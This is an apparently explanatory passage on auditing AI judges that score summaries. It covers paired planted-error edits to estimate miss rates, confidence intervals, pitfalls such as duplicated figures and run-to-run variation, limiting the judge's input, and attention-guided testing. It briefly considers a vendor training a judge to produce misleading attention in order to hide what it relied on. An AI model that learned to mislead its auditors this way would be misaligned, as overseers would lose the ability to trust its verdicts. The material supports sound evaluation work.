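To estimate a miss rate, the auditor has to keep the pairs in which the score didn't move. Suppose the auditor takes 300 accurate summaries of different documents and changes one figure in each source, so that the summary becomes wrong. As a control, the auditor also tries changing a figure that the summary doesn't mention. Before running the judge, the auditor decides that a fall of at least one point in the expected score counts as a response. These are the invented results:

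| | Score fell after the control edit | Score did not fall after the control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Score fell after the planted error | 6 | 270 |
| Score did not fall after the planted error | 3 | 21 |

The judge missed 24 of the 300 errors, a miss rate of 8%. It also reacted to 9 of the control edits, or 3%, so $\Delta$ is 0.92 − 0.03 = 0.89. The six cases where both edits lowered the score are weak evidence that the judge caught the error, because it may have been reacting to any changed number.

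The true miss rate could differ from 8% because the 300 documents are only a sample. With $\hat m = 0.08$, $n = 300$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% range of

$$\frac{\hat m + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 5\% \text{ to } 12\%.$$

If the judge had missed none of the errors, the upper bound would be about 1%, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

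These figures assume that the tests are independent. Planting ten errors in each of 30 documents would give less information than 300 independent tests, because a judge that misses one error in a document may be more likely to miss the others. Ghafouri therefore kept records from the same task together when calculating the intervals.

The miss rate also applies only to errors like the planted ones, and real errors may be harder to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the same judge scored 0.939 on pairs with planted errors but 0.827 on pairs with errors that physicians had curated. Omissions were far harder to detect, and even the best set-ups caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of them. An 8% miss rate for changed figures therefore doesn't measure how often the judge would notice that a summary leaves out a major loss.

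An 8% miss rate describes the judge across many documents. It doesn't mean that a particular score has a 92% chance of having depended on the revenue figures. The disputed document may be unusually long, or the judge may have based that score on something else. To make a claim about one verdict, the auditor has to edit that document. The auditor could then say that, for this judge, prompt and document, changing the source's revenue from 4.2 to 2.4 million raised the expected score from 2.1 to 4.4. If the judge always gives the same output for the same input, one pair of runs is enough to show this. But the result doesn't extend to other documents, so a company that handles millions of verdicts needs a tested miss rate for the judge and individual tests for disputed verdicts.

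### How a paired test can mislead

Duplicated evidence is probably the most common cause of false negatives. If a sentence and a table both give the revenue, changing only the sentence might move the judge's score from 2.1 to 2.2, and changing only the table might not move it at all, while changing both raises it to 4.4. Editing one copy also makes the source contradict itself, and the judge may react to the contradiction.

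The auditor should therefore search for every copy of the figure, including statements that imply it, such as "revenue rose 5% from 4.0 million". The auditor should then change each copy separately and all of them together. With ten copies, this takes 11 edited runs, while testing every combination would take 1,023.

Such statements can also make an edit change more than the auditor intended. If revenue becomes 2.4 million, the growth sentence has to change to a 40% fall, and the judge may then respond to the gloomier tone. Leaving the sentence alone creates a contradiction, and deleting it creates an unfamiliar kind of input. A smaller change, such as 4.2 to 4.1, is often easier, as is changing a figure that nothing else in the document depends on. Ghafouri faced the same problem with medication doses, and updated the agent's final answer whenever it mentioned a dose that the planted error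 had changed.

Edits written by a language model may also differ in style from the rest of the text. Vasava and Jiang had GPT-4o insert the errors, then manually checked about 20 pairs of each kind, and usually 19 or 20 passed. A simple program can confirm that only the intended words changed. The auditor should also start half of the pairs from a wrong figure and correct it, so that the judge can't do well just by spotting the edited document.

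Random variation can make an edit seem to affect the verdict when it doesn't. Kim and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes the model choose its most likely next token each time, yet agreement between two runs of the same prompt ranged from 64.3% to 97.7%. The least consistent judge, which used a ten-point scale, changed its score on more than a third of the items despite identical input. An auditor who compared one original run with one edited run could easily mistake such a change for evidence that the verdict depends on the edited content.

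The remedy is to repeat both runs. Suppose the auditor runs the evaluator five times on each version of the document, and every score for the edited version is higher than every score for the original. If the edit had no effect, every ordering of the ten scores would be equally likely, and the chance of this result would be 1 in 252. Comparing expected scores instead of whole-number ratings also helps.

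### Restricting what the judge sees

If the judge never receives the irrelevant content, there is no need to test whether its verdict depends on it. A judge given a summary without an author label can't favour the author because of the label, although it may still recognise the author's style.

Judges may need only a small part of the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the judge fixed and varied only what it could see. On a benchmark of factual claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source (0.5 is chance) and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. In another experiment, the judge saw only the 11% of the source most relevant to the text it was checking, and it still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Another language model decided whether each of the judge's complaints identified a real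 error, so the 98% figure may be somewhat too high or too low.

Irrelevant material can make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors it found by 2 to 5 points. In Ghafouri's study, showing judges the agent's own reasoning, which might seem helpful, didn't improve their performance overall and reduced their detection of misreported values by 0.18.

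The summary judge could receive only the source passages about revenue and the one claim it has to check. The auditor would then know that the relevant figures were present and that the score couldn't depend on the length or style of the rest of the summary. The judge could still ignore the figures, so the paired edits remain necessary, but the auditor would have far less other content to rule out. The auditor also has to test the step that selects the passages, because it can introduce new mistakes. If it leaves out a footnote that corrects the revenue figure, the judge will give the wrong score with high confidence.

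Another approach makes the judge commit to its evidence before it gives a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open-weight judges to write notes with supporting quotations, and then to score two summaries using only those notes. In most of their tests, the two summaries had the same content in different words, and their labels were false. When the judges were given the true labels, those with an ordinary prompt changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, compared with 5–22% for those that had written notes first. Judges simply asked to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency still changed their verdicts in 76–82% of cases.

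Tapwal and colleagues don't report confidence intervals. Their prompt also contains the labels and the full texts, so the restriction works only if the judge follows the instruction to use nothing but the notes. Giving only the notes to a second judge would enforce the restriction. The first judge could still write biased notes, but the auditor could read them and test them with paired edits.

A checklist makes the last step of the verdict easier to audit. In Asgari and colleagues' main design, a report passes only if the judge answers "yes" to every question, so anyone can see which answers caused a failure. The auditor still has to test whether the answer to "Does the revenue figure match the source?" depends on the two figures, but doesn't have to work out how much that answer counted in the verdict.

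### Using attention to choose what to test

Paired edits require many runs when the auditor doesn't know which content the judge relied on. If a source has 200 passages, changing each one separately takes 200 runs, plus one on the original document. A fitted attention score such as AT2 can rank all the passages from a single run, and the auditor can then edit the top ten.

Attention is much safer as a guide to which passages to edit than as proof. If the ranking puts an irrelevant passage first, the auditor edits it, sees no change in the score and has wasted one run. The more serious risk is that the ranking puts an important passage near the bottom, either by accident or because the vendor trained the judge to produce misleading attention. The auditor should therefore always edit the passages marked in advance, whatever their rank, and a random sample of low-ranked ones.

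If the auditor edits 20 of the 190 low-ranked passages and no edit changes the score, up to about one in seven of the 190 could still matter, at 95% confidence. The auditor can strengthen the test by replacing all 190 at once with ordinary passages on the same subjects. If the score changes, the auditor can test each half of the passages separately, then keep halving the group that changes the score until one passage remains. This takes about eight rounds if only one passage is responsible.
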